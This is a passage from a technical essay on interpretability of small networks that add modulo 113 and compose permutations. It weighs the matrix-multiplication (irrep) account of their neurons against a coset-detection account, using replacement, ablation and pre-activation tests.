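109 − 39(cos wa + cos wb) − 76(sin wa + sin wb) − 10 cos wa cos wb + 38 sin wa sin wb + 36(sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb)

By the identities above, the product terms equal −24 cos(w(a + b)) + 36 sin(w(a + b)) + 14 cos(w(a − b)). The waves are scaled to the same overall size, so each term's contribution to the variance is proportional to its squared coefficient. Waves in a alone or b alone make up about 78% of the formula's variance, the terms in a + b about 20%, and the term in a − b the remaining 2%. Someone who recorded only this neuron would have little reason to say that it computes a function of the sum.

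### The replacements

The main interventions on the neurons gave these results:

| Intervention | Test loss | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| Insert the fitted polynomials in 433 neurons | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | up 3% |
| Keep only the terms in cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | down 77% |
| Keep only the ten directions that the readout uses | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | down 50% |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 | worse than a uniform guess |

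With 32-bit numbers, the smallest nonzero loss a single input can have is 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, and anything smaller rounds to zero. Nanda and Lieberum avoided this problem in training by converting the logits to 64 bits.

To test whether the readout depends on anything in the 433 neurons that the polynomials omit, Nanda and colleagues replaced each of these neurons with its own nine-term polynomial and left the other 79 alone. The replacement removed up to 15% of a neuron's variance, but accuracy did not change and the loss rose by only 3%, so very little of what was removed matters for the answer.

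The same result is almost no evidence that the network adds. The four product terms can form cos(w(a − b)), which is cos(wa) cos(wb) + sin(wa) sin(wb), as easily as cos(w(a + b)). A network that subtracts would also pass this test if its neurons were equally tidy, because the coefficients come from its activations and not from a theory of what it computes.

A stricter test restricts each neuron to its terms in cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies. A network that subtracts would fail this test because the restriction removes the terms in a − b that it relies on. This network performs better under the restriction, so the part of the activations that depends on the sum is enough for the readout.

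The 77% fall is also easier to interpret than the 70% fall in the permutation network, which could have come from less noise or from a larger scale. Over the complete set of pairs, waves of different kinds are uncorrelated, so deleting some terms does not change the fitted coefficients of the others. The terms in a + b therefore enter the readout at their original size, and the improvement must come from the deletions. The improvement is in confidence rather than correctness. If a single wrong answer accounted for all the loss, the fall would correspond to a rise in the correct answer's margin from about 15.2 to 16.7.

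The third test in the table projects the activations onto the ten directions that the readout mostly uses. If the readout used only those directions, the projection could not change any logit. The loss halves only because the remaining 0.55% of the weights was adding something unhelpful to the logits. Like any projection, this test confirms where the readout gets its information, but not what the ten sums contain.

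The network needs the ten directions, since removing them raises the loss to 5.27. This is above the 4.73 of a uniform guess, so the remaining logits make the correct answer less likely, on average, than guessing would. These logits come from the skip connection and the same small remainder of the weights.

Nanda and colleagues also applied the formula directly to the output, replacing all 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of a, b and c, with a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five key frequencies. With five fitted coefficients, this sum explains 95% of the variance in the logits, and the loss falls to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. That loss is slightly lower than in the strict neuron test, but the result is weaker evidence about the neurons because the replacement bypasses them.

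A function can match a network's outputs without showing how the computation is spread across its neurons. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks without attention to add modulo 31, using two learning rules. In both cases, a trigonometric function fitted to the logits classified every unseen pair correctly. But one rule produced networks that spread the computation over the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, and the other over about 254.

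The neuron-level losses in the table come from a single trained network. Nanda and colleagues also tested the logits of four other networks, which differed only in their random starting point. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70% to 74%, and deleting the key frequencies raised it to between 6.5 and 11. The networks had learned different key frequencies, three or four each.

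### What the strict test throws away

The two neuron replacements support different claims because the polynomials keep the waves in a alone and b alone, while the strict test deletes them. With the polynomials, the inserted activations resemble the real ones, so the small change in loss supports a description of what the neurons contain. For the neuron written out above, the strict test discards about 80% of the variance the formula describes. It also removes the constant, which leaves a wave that is negative on about half of all pairs, and a ReLU neuron cannot output a negative number. The large fall in loss therefore supports a claim about what the readout uses, but does not show that each neuron's activation is close to cos(w(a + b)).

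The readout does not need most of each neuron's activation because the deleted terms largely cancel when it adds the neurons together. Nanda and Lieberum observed this cancellation in the logits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the cancellation in a simpler network that has no attention and adds modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights follow cos(wn + φ), where the phase φ shifts the wave sideways, and its output weights follow cos(wc + 2φ). Within a cluster, the phases are spread almost evenly around the circle.

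The effect of this arrangement follows from multiplying a term in the activation by the output weight. A wave in a alone gives

cos(wa + φ) cos(wc + 2φ) = ½ cos(w(a + c) + 3φ) + ½ cos(w(a − c) − φ)

Both parts still contain φ, so they average to zero over a cluster with evenly spread phases. A wave in the sum has twice the phase, and gives

cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) cos(wc + 2φ) = ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ) + ½ cos(w(a + b − c))

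The last part contains no φ. Every neuron in the cluster contributes it with the same sign, and it is the score that the algorithm requires. Real phases are never perfectly evenly spread, so the other terms don't cancel completely. Deleting those terms from each neuron removes what is left of them, which is probably a large part of why the loss fell in the network that adds modulo 113.

### Where the products come from

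The explanation so far assumes the product terms are already present. The sum of a wave in a and a wave in b contains no products, so a nonlinear step must create them. Two steps in the network could do this.

Attention is one source of these products. The weight that a head gives to a is close to ½ plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. The head multiplies this weight by the sines and cosines it copies from a, which creates products directly. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that do this, one at k = 35 and one at k = 52. The other two heads both have attention patterns at k = 42, but these patterns are opposite and the heads' outputs are nearly identical, so the products cancel and the heads only make the original waves larger. Attention therefore supplies no products for three of the five key frequencies, 14, 41 and 42.

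At those frequencies the products must come from ReLU, which Nanda and Lieberum found surprising. They give an approximation that shows it is possible:

ReLU(0.5 + cos wa + cos wb) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos wa + 0.695 cos wb + 0.43 cos wa cos wb

Four neurons like this could produce the cosine of the sum. Negating both cosines inside the ReLU flips the sign of the two single waves but not of their product, so adding the outputs of the original and negated neurons cancels the single waves and leaves 1.42 + 0.86 cos wa cos wb. A second pair, with sines in place of cosines, gives 1.42 + 0.86 sin wa sin wb. Subtracting the second pair from the first leaves 0.86 cos(w(a + b)). The parity neurons use the same method with signs in place of waves.

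This shows that ReLU neurons could form the products this way, but not that these neurons do. The replacements can't show how these neurons form the products, because they overwrite the neurons after the products already exist, and Nanda and colleagues did not derive the polynomials' coefficients from the neurons' incoming weights. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) criticize the earlier work for describing what enters and leaves the ReLU layer but not how the layer turns one into the other.

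The algorithm described here needs multiplication, but *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that transformers of nearly the same design can add by a different algorithm that needs only absolute values. Yip and colleagues later explained the ReLU layer of those networks as a form of numerical integration.

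## Matrix entries in a network that multiplies permutations

The sine and cosine of w(a + b) are entries of a 2 × 2 rotation matrix, so one can describe the addition algorithm as matrix multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues used this observation to extend the algorithm to any finite group. They tested it mainly on the 120 permutations of five objects, because every finite group has the same structure as a subgroup of some group of permutations. They used 40% of the 14,400 pairs to train the 128-neuron network described at the start, making 250,000 passes over them, and measured its loss on the rest.

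### Matrices and traces

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network does the following:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), where ρ is an irrep.
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The readout gives each possible answer c the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) as its score. Here c⁻¹ is the inverse of c, and the trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its main diagonal.
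4. It adds up these scores over the irreps that the network has learned.

As in the addition algorithm, the third step needs only fixed weights, which here are the entries of ρ(c⁻¹).

The right answer always gets the highest possible score. The product ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) equals ρ(abc⁻¹), and abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab. The identity's matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its trace is d, the number of rows. No other permutation can have a larger trace. Repeating any permutation enough times returns the objects to their original order, so some power of its matrix is the identity matrix. The matrix's d eigenvalues, the factors by which it multiplies certain vectors, are therefore complex numbers with absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it can't exceed d, and it equals d only if they are all 1, which makes the matrix the identity matrix.

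Several permutations can share that matrix. The sign irrep assigns +1 to all 60 even permutations, so it gives 60 answers the top score. The standard irrep assigns a different matrix to every permutation of five objects, so only the right answer gets its top score of 4. Its trace is the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus 1, which gives these scores:

| How abc⁻¹ moves the objects | Number of answers c | Standard trace | Sign |
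|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (right answer) | 1 | 4 | +1 |
| Swaps two | 10 | 2 | −1 |
| Cycles three | 20 | 1 | +1 |
| Swaps two separate pairs | 15 | 0 | +1 |
| Cycles four | 30 | 0 | −1 |
| Cycles three and swaps the other two | 20 | −1 | −1 |
| Cycles all five | 24 | −1 | +1 |

The ten closest rivals all have the wrong sign. The sign irrep therefore helps most where the standard irrep is weakest.

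Modular addition is a special case. Each frequency k gives an irrep that represents the number n as a rotation by the angle wn. Multiplying the matrices for a, b and −c gives a rotation by w(a + b − c), whose trace, 2cos(w(a + b − c)), is twice the score in the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues. The trace is 2 for the right answer and 1.997 for the closest wrong answer, a much narrower gap than in the standard irrep, where the traces are 4 and 2.

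### What the neurons contain

For both a and b, the sign irrep accounts for 6.95% of the variation in the embedding weights and the standard irrep for 93.0%, leaving almost nothing unexplained. In the readout weights, they account for 9.58% and 84.5%, leaving 5.96% unexplained.

The neurons divide in the same way, into the seven sign neurons and the 119 standard neurons. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, give a reason to expect such clusters. They studied networks that square each pre-activation instead of applying ReLU, and approximated early training on the complete multiplication table. They proved that, under this approximation, each neuron starting from random weights converges with probability one to a single irrep, together with its complex conjugate if the two differ. The proof does not cover ReLU, but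 it makes an accident of one training run a less likely explanation for the clusters.

Chughtai and colleagues then split each cluster's activations into terms that vary with the matrix for a, the matrix for b and the matrix for ab:

| Neurons | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 sign neurons | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| 119 standard neurons | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

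In the standard neurons, the attributed quantity, ρ(ab), explains 11.3% of the variance, while the two input matrices explain about 77%. The claim that these neurons compute ρ(ab) is therefore about a small subspace of their activations. It would be wrong as a description of how a typical standard neuron's activation changes from one input to the next.

Much of this imbalance is unavoidable. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and the pre-activation z is a sum L(a) + R(b), so the z/2 term contains no interaction between a and b. If the distribution of z is symmetric around 0, then z and |z| are uncorrelated, and the z/2 term accounts for at least half of the activation's variance. A low figure for ρ(ab) is therefore not evidence against the algorithm, because any ReLU network that multiplied matrices in this way would also have to contain a good deal of ρ(a) and ρ(b).

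Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices. They projected the activations onto the subspace for ρ(ab) and changed its coordinates, and the result matched the standard irrep's matrices with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. They could not do this for irreps that the network had not learned. The match shows that none of the 16 matrix entries is missing, but the small size of the error adds little to this, because the projection had already discarded everything except combinations of those entries. A suitable change of coordinates will then recover the entries exactly as long as the neurons contain 16 independent combinations of them.

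### Replacing and removing the product

The central test overwrites the neurons with the entries of ρ(ab). These are its results alongside those of the other interventions on the hidden layer:

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace the neurons with entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b) | no change |
| Remove the sign of ab | 0.0009 |
| Remove the standard ρ(ab) | 7.55 |
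| Keep only the 17 directions the readout mostly uses | down 12% |
| Keep only what the rest of the readout's weights use | 4.80 |

The replacement and the removals support each other. The 11.3% of the variance that comes from the standard ρ(ab) is essential, while the 77% that comes from ρ(a) and ρ(b) does not affect the loss. Without the standard ρ(ab), the loss is 7.55, compared with 4.79 for a uniform guess and 4.09 (ln 60) for a network that computed only the parity of the product and guessed among the 60 remaining answers. Whatever remains in the activations must therefore be pushing the readout towards wrong answers.

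Chughtai and colleagues do not say how they scaled the inserted entries or how they distributed the 16 entries of the standard matrix over 119 neurons. The scale could matter a great deal, because if the logits followed the table of traces exactly, making them about 8% larger would lower the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.00 × 10⁻⁷.

A test on the logits makes this explanation less likely. The network produces 1.7 million logits, one for each combination of a, b and c. Their correlation is 0.767 with the standard trace, 0.509 with the sign trace and zero with the traces of all other irreps. Chughtai and colleagues replaced the logits with a weighted sum of the two traces. This sum explains 84.8% of the variance, and it too lowers the loss by 70%. (They also write that removing the remaining 15% of the logits leaves the loss unchanged. The two statements conflict, since both interventions amount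 to keeping only the two traces.)

In the logit test, the scale comes from the network. Traces of different irreps are uncorrelated, so deleting the rest of the logits does not change the two fitted weights. The average margin does not change either. The group has seven irreps, and a weighted sum of their traces can take any seven values on the seven rows of the table. If the deleted part changed the average logit in any row, it would therefore correlate with one of the traces. It does not, so it averages to zero in every row, including the one for right answers. The loss falls because the deletion removes variation around the average, which is the convexity effect described earlier.

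Replacing the neurons produces almost the same loss as replacing the logits, as expected if the inserted entries were about as large as the terms they replaced. The two tests are not independent evidence, because the readout is linear and turns the entries of ρ(ab) into traces, so a network that passes one test should pass the other.

The traces also roughly predict the loss without the sign. The two correlations imply that the sign trace has about 0.66 times the weight of the standard trace. The highest-scoring wrong answers are then the 20 that differ from the right one by a cycle of three, and they score 3 units lower. A loss of 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ means that each unit corresponds to about 5.7 in the logits. Without the sign, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the ten that differ by one swap. They score only 2 units lower, so the loss should rise to about 0.0001. Chughtai and colleagues measured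 0.0009 when they removed the sign from the neurons and 0.0006 when they removed it from the logits. Both measurements include the noise that the calculation leaves out, which would raise them.

### The same test on seven groups

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, using four networks of the original design and four one-layer transformers for each group. C113 and C118 are the cyclic groups of addition modulo 113 and 118. D59 and D61 consist of the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides. S5 and S6 consist of the permutations of five and six objects, and A5 consists of the even permutations of five objects.

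For these networks, they reported a restricted loss rather than the replacement test. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the activations except the terms in ρ(ab) for the network's key irreps. An irrep is key if the correlation between its trace and the logits is above 0.005. The deletion removes the terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b), any terms in ρ(ab) for other irreps, and the remainder. The readout's weights are unchanged. Restricted loss involves no choice of scale, because the surviving terms keep their original coefficients.

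| Group | Original design: test loss | Restricted loss | Transformer: test loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C113 | 1.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.88 × 10⁻³ | 2.67 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.12 × 10⁻² |
| C118 | 5.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.60 × 10⁻³ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.255 |
| D59 | 6.34 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.60 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.20 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.82 × 10⁻⁵ |
| D61 | 1.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.69 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.63 × 10⁻² | 9.60 × 10⁻² |
| S5 | 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.21 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.43 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.44 × 10⁻⁹ |
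| S6 | 4.95 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.66 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.21 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A5 | 1.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.28 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.88 × 10⁻² | 7.70 × 10⁻⁴ |

Chughtai and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the restriction "does not affect performance". For networks of the original design, that understates the improvement on five of the groups, where the loss falls by 75% to 98%. It is wrong for the cyclic groups, where restriction multiplies the loss by about 420 for C113 and 670 for C118, and in the transformers by about 79,000 and 1.5 million. Most of these losses are still small in absolute terms. A loss of 6.88 × 10⁻³, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 99.3% for the right answer. But the algorithm was supposed to account for all of the network's performance, and here it accounts for much less.

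The averages over four networks also obscure differences between individual networks. Restriction raises the loss in 20 of the 56 networks, of which six have the original design (all cyclic) and 14 are transformers. One C113 network of the original design improves, from 5.89 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.96 × 10⁻⁶, while the other three get worse. The A5 transformers improve by 98% on average only because one of them started with a test loss of 0.195. In two of the other three, restriction raises the loss about ten thousandfold. The worst result is for a C118 transformer, whose loss rises from 1.59 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.01.

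Removing the terms in ρ(ab) has a more uniform effect, raising the average loss on the training pairs to at least 5.95 for every group and both designs. So all the networks depend on these terms, even where the terms for the key irreps are not enough.

If the restriction raises the loss, it must have deleted a constant or something that depends only on the product ab, because keeping all such terms could never raise the loss. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average over the 120 pairs of permutations that have the same product keeps the neuron's mean and its terms in ρ(ab) for every irrep, and deletes everything else. All 120 pairs have the same right answer, the readout is linear and the loss is convex, so this replacement cannot raise the mean loss. The restriction most likely deleted terms from irreps just below the threshold of 0.005, or the neurons' mean activations if it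 drops those too.

Minor irreps could matter more in cyclic groups, where the key frequencies separate the correct answer only slightly from its closest rivals. *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, a write-up of a newcomer's first interpretability project, reports a related result for a transformer trained on C113. Three irreps accounted for 94% of the variation in its embedding. Deleting any one of them raised the test loss by between 9 and 17, while deleting any other irrep raised it by at most 0.05. But deleting all the others at once lowered accuracy from 99.77% to 97%, so the small irreps did matter collectively.

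This cannot be the whole explanation, because the transformers of Nanda and colleagues, which had the same design and task, improved when their logits were restricted to three or four key frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. The one small replication, mapreader4's *A short replication of Bilal Chughtai's paper "A Toy Model of Universality"* (2024), does not settle it either. It confirmed the findings about the embeddings, readout weights and logits in four networks trained on C113, but did not repeat the neuron analysis or the ablations.

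The averaging argument also applies to the 70% fall in the main network. Any network with a linear readout would do at least as well over the complete set of pairs if one replaced its activations with their averages for each product, however it had computed the product. The direction of the change is therefore weak evidence for matrix multiplication. The more specific finding is that the readout can pick out one answer from 120 using only two of the seven irreps, which have 17 matrix entries between them. A network whose readout relied on other functions of ab would have failed that test.

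### The missing multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues wrote out the multiplication in full for the seven sign neurons, but only suggested how the 119 standard neurons might do it. In suitable coordinates, most entries of the matrices are 0, 1 or −1, and four ReLU neurons are enough to multiply two such numbers, x and y.

The first two neurons, ReLU(x + y − 1) and ReLU(−x − y − 1), add up to 1 if x and y are both 1 or both −1, and to 0 otherwise. The other two have −y in place of y, so they add up to 1 if one number is 1 and the other is −1, and to 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second total from the first gives xy.

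The network is unlikely to use this method unmodified. Each ReLU needs a constant of −1, and the hidden layer has no bias term to supply it. The embeddings are also an unlikely source, because a constant belongs to the trivial irrep and they contain almost nothing except the sign and standard irreps.

The network also has too few neurons, only 119, to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way. That takes 64 multiplications, or 256 neurons at four per multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues expect the network to use something more efficient, such as Strassen's algorithm, which uses fewer multiplications and more additions. Applied twice, it still needs 49 multiplications, or 196 neurons. The network could approximate the product in some other way, and the 12.1% remainder in the standard neurons may be a by-product of such an approximation.

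Squaring would make the step easier, since xy = ¼((x + y)² − (x − y)²) holds for all numbers and ReLU has no such exact identity. In the squaring networks that He and colleagues analyse, each neuron ends up using a single number from each input matrix. These numbers are pᵀρ(a)q and qᵀρ(b)r, where p, q and r are vectors. Squaring their sum produces a term equal to twice their product. If several neurons share p and r while their vectors q form a full set of perpendicular unit vectors, the products add up to pᵀρ(a)ρ(b)r, which is one entry of ρ(ab) in suitable coordinates.

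Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, object that this account does not explain the ReLU computations. They trace the multiplication step to a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits their work with unifying the irrep and coset accounts. Stander and colleagues go further, reporting that they found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, apart from the multiplication of signs.

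## Holding a value and computing it by a stated method

Chughtai and colleagues could put the entries of ρ(ab) in place of the neurons' activations and cut the loss by 70%, yet Stander and colleagues found no sign that the neurons multiply matrices. These findings conflict only if the replacement test is evidence of multiplication. To get from the test to that mechanism, one has to accept four claims:

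1. When the readout receives the entries of ρ(ab) instead of the neurons' activations, it gives the right answers.
2. The neurons of the unmodified network hold those entries.
3. The unmodified network's answers depend on them.
4. The neurons produce the entries by multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b).

The replacement test shows what the readout does with the entries. In other experiments, Chughtai and colleagues showed that the neurons hold the entries, which they recovered by projection, and that the answers depend on them. None of these experiments tests for multiplication, because each one alters the activations after ReLU has produced them. The argument for multiplication was that no other way was known to get from ρ(a) and ρ(b) to ρ(ab), which is reasonable until someone finds one.

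### The inserted values contain the answer

To run the test, the researcher multiplies a by b, looks up the matrix for the product and inserts its entries. No two permutations share a matrix in the standard irrep, so ρ(ab) determines ab. The researcher has therefore already done the network's task, and the readout only has to convert the matrix into a logit.

A network that had memorised all 14,400 products and stored each one as a 4 × 4 matrix would pass the test just as well with the same readout. The objection also applies to the network that adds modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, the cosine and sine of w(a + b) at any one key frequency together identify which of the 113 possible sums is correct, so inserting them supplies the answer.

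The test still gives evidence about the form of the answer, because this readout could not use most other codes for ab, such as the binary digits of its position in a list of the 120 permutations. But the same readout would work with any hidden layer that provides the entries of ρ(ab), or weighted sums from which one can recover them.

### A neuron that compares positions

Stander and colleagues proposed that the neurons detect cosets. Their main example is a neuron that helps determine whether the product sends object 1 to position 5. In this example, a acts first and b second, the reverse of the order used so far.

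Suppose a sends 1 to position k, and b sends position m to position 5. The product sends 1 to 5 exactly when k and m are equal. The permutations that share a value of k form a coset, and so do those that share a value of m. The neuron's pre-activation is the sum of a left value, which depends only on k, and a right value, which depends only on m:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
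| Left value, if a sends 1 to this position | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right value, if b sends this position to 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If a sends 1 to k and b sends m to 5, the left value is 6 − 2k and the right value is 2m − 6, so the pre-activation is 2(m − k). It is 0 when the product sends 1 to 5 and nonzero otherwise. For example, if a sends 1 to 2 and b sends 2 to 5, the values 2 and −2 cancel. If b instead sends 4 to 5, the sum is 4 and the neuron fires.

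ReLU removes half of this information, because the neuron is silent when m is less than k as well as when the two are equal. The neuron fires on 10 of the 25 equally common combinations of k and m, and the product never sends 1 to 5 in those cases. The product sends 1 to 5 in only a third of the 15 cases where the neuron is silent. A partner neuron with all the values negated fires when m is less than k, and the two activations add up to 2|m − k|, which is 0 only when the product sends 1 to 5.

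This sum can be 2, 4, 6 or 8 when the product sends 1 anywhere other than 5, so it is not yet a clean on/off signal. Its average over all input pairs with a given product is exactly 0 if the product sends 1 to 5 and exactly 4 otherwise. The variation around these averages depends on a and b separately, and a readout that combines many neurons with different values can cancel much of it.

### Why coset counts look like traces

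There are 25 switches of this kind, one for each object and each position it can go to. Whenever the switch for "1 goes to 5" is on, the readout can lower the logits of the 24 answers that send 1 to 5. After all 25 switches have acted, the logit of each answer c has dropped by one unit for every object that c and ab send to different positions, so the logit of the right answer, ab, has not dropped at all.

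Ranking the answers this way is the same as ranking them by how many objects c and ab agree on, or how many cosets they share. This count equals the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which is the standard trace plus 1. A network that only counted shared cosets would therefore produce logits that correlate perfectly with the standard trace. Stander and colleagues prove a more general result for any set of cosets whose membership functions involve only the trivial irrep and one other.

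The replacement test can't separate the two accounts either, because inserting the coset memberships amounts to inserting the entries of ρ(ab) in different coordinates. The permutation ab can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix with one entry for each pair of object and position, equal to 1 if ab sends the object to that position and 0 otherwise. These 25 entries are the 25 coset memberships. As described earlier, removing the direction with equal coordinates turns these 5 × 5 matrices into the 4 × 4 matrices of the standard irrep. Each membership is therefore a constant plus a fixed weighted sum of the 16 entries of ρ(ab), and each of those entries is a weighted sum of memberships.

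Recovering the matrices from the activations has the same limitation. Averaging the activations of coset neurons over inputs with the same product gives the memberships exactly, so a suitable projection and change of coordinates would recover ρ(ab) from these averages with almost no error.

The worked neuron even accounts for how the variance in the network of Chughtai and colleagues divides up. Treating all 25 combinations of k and m as equally likely, one can calculate how much of the variance of ReLU(2(m − k)) comes from a alone, from b alone and from ab:

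| | a alone | b alone | ab | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked coset neuron, calculated | 38.8% | 38.8% | 11.8% | 10.6% |
| 119 standard neurons, measured | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The coset neuron produces the remainder without any multiplication, because its activation depends on how far apart k and m are. The match requires evenly spread values. If positions 1 and 2 had one value and positions 3, 4 and 5 another, the share for ab would fall to 7.9% and the remainder would rise to 23.7%. The calculation shows only that coset neurons fit these measurements, since other kinds of neuron might give the same split.

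### Evidence from the pre-activations

The best evidence for cosets comes from the neurons' inputs. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on the permutations of five objects and 100 on those of six, and plotted the neurons' values before ReLU. The first clue was a neuron whose left values were nearly constant on each of the six cosets of a 20-member subgroup, the permutations that take x to ux + v modulo 5.

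To measure this, they added up the variances of a neuron's left or right values within each coset and divided the sum by the overall variance. The result is 0 if the values are constant on every coset, and roughly the number of cosets if the values are unrelated to the cosets. For the neuron just described, it fell from 2.96 after 100,000 training steps to below 10⁻⁵ after 130,000.

For each neuron, Stander and colleagues then searched all 156 subgroups of the five-object group, or all 1,455 of the six-object group, for the one that gave the lowest score. The search has to leave out the subgroup containing only the identity, because its cosets have one member each and any function is constant on them. Over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, most of them below 10⁻⁶.

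The matrix account does not predict that a neuron's left value takes only five values. If the left value could be any weighted sum of the 16 entries of ρ(a), it would usually be different for each of the 120 permutations. A left value that takes only five values uses a particular weighted sum that depends only on where a single object goes.

The ablations add less evidence. Removing every neuron with a score of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks, and accuracy fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. But fewer than 1% of neurons score that high, so this removes only about one neuron out of 128 from a typical network. A cutoff of 10⁻⁷ is a better test because it removes more neurons. The median network lost 42, and the median accuracy was still 100%, although many networks failed. All of these results also measure accuracy, which is less sensitive than loss.

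### Interventions before the ReLU

Stander and colleagues also changed what goes into the neurons, which a replacement test never does. These are the averages over their 128 five-object networks:

| Intervention | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding only | 0% | 22.39 |
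| Reverse the sign of the right embedding only | 0% | 22.36 |
| Use the absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Add noise with mean 0 and variance 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Add noise with mean 1 and variance 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Add noise with mean −1 and variance 1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

Stander and colleagues present these results as predictions of the coset account. The important property of the worked neuron is whether its left and right values cancel. They still cancel if both signs are reversed, but not if only one is. The absolute value gives the combined output of both ReLU neurons in a pair, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

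Matrix multiplication also predicts the sign results. Negating both embeddings gives (−ρ(a))(−ρ(b)), which is still ρ(ab). Negating one gives −ρ(ab), so the right answer gets the lowest score. This would explain why accuracy is 0% rather than the 0.8% expected from random guessing. Coset neurons produce a similar reversal. With the left values negated, the average output of the worked pair is 4.8 when the product sends 1 to 5 and 2.8 when it doesn't, so the readout lowers the right answer's score.

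The lower loss with absolute values has a simpler explanation that fits both accounts, although Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account cannot explain it. For any pre-activation z, |z| = 2ReLU(z) − z. Since z is a sum L(a) + R(b), subtracting it changes only the terms that depend on a alone or b alone, and Chughtai and colleagues had already found that removing such terms does not change the loss. The remaining change doubles every activation, and so every logit. If ten to twenty wrong answers contribute equally to a loss of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶, doubling the logits lowers it to between 2 × 10⁻¹³ and 4 × 10⁻¹³. The measured loss is 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. Likewise, ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z explains why reversing both signs had no effect.

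Exchanging the embeddings doesn't settle the question. If the exchange had made the network multiply in the opposite order, the network would have been right on the 5.8% of pairs for which ab = ba and confidently wrong on most of the others. The measured loss is instead close to 4.79, the loss of a uniform guess, as one would expect if each embedding had gone into weights trained for the other.

Noise with a mean of 1 does far more harm than noise with a mean of −1. The coset account would explain this difference, because a coset neuron should be exactly at its threshold for some products. An upward shift makes it fire on those products, while a downward shift keeps it silent. The matrix account gives no reason for so many pre-activations to be near zero. Even so, this is weaker evidence than the coset scores, which measure the claimed pattern directly.

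### What remains of the matrix account

Stander and colleagues confirmed the earlier findings that the logits correlate with traces and that the weights and activations concentrate on a few irreps. They could not reproduce two others. Apart from the sign irrep, they found no evidence that the embeddings or the unembedding act as lookup tables for matrices, or that the hidden layer multiplies matrices. They did not repeat all of the earlier ablations, and none of their interventions replaced the neurons with entries of ρ(ab).

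The disagreement about lookup tables is narrower than it sounds, because a function that depends only on where one object goes consists entirely of the trivial and standard irreps. Embeddings full of such functions would appear to contain the standard irrep, and the functions for all five objects together would contain all 16 entries of that irrep's matrices in some set of coordinates. So the layer as a whole contains the matrices, even if no neuron uses them as matrices.

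When Chughtai and colleagues plotted the embeddings of their main network in two dimensions, the permutations formed clusters that matched the cosets of a 12-member subgroup. They reported this in an appendix but doubted that it was meaningful, because the subgroup varied between runs and the plotting method is partly random.

The irreps also describe a pattern that cosets don't explain. One example is the ten-member subgroup of rotations and reflections of a pentagon. Its membership function is spread mainly over two irreps, with 45.5% in each. But when networks learn neurons for this subgroup, each set of neurons concentrates on one of the two, and which one varies between runs. Stander and colleagues point out that these neurons behave identically, although they would count as different circuits under the matrix account. They have no firm explanation for why coset neurons concentrate on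 a single irrep.

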